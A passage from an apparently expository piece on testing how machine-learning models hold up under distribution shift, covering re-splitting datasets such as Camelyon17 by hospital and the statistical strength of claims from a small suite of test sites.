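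Much of the work has also been done already. Yu and colleagues have released 1,444 trained classifiers, and Taori and colleagues have released their testbed. New splits of existing data can supply further shifts. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how road users and other moving agents will travel, measures a property of each recorded scene and holds out the scenes at one end of the range for testing. This keeps the labels and data format the same and requires no new data collection. The same approach would work for images. With Camelyon17, a developer could hold out each of the five hospitals in turn and train on the other four. That would give five test hospitals instead of one, although the results would not be fully independent because the training sets overlap.

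Even with more computing, re-splitting can only rearrange the hospitals, scanners and years already recorded, so a developer who wants to make a claim about new hospitals will still have to label some X-rays from them. A smaller suite can support a weaker claim. If the proxy didn't fail at any of ten hospitals, the results would support a claim that its failure rate is no more than 26 per cent. That is too weak to justify relying on the proxy alone, but it may be enough to justify using it to decide which hospitals should label a sample first.
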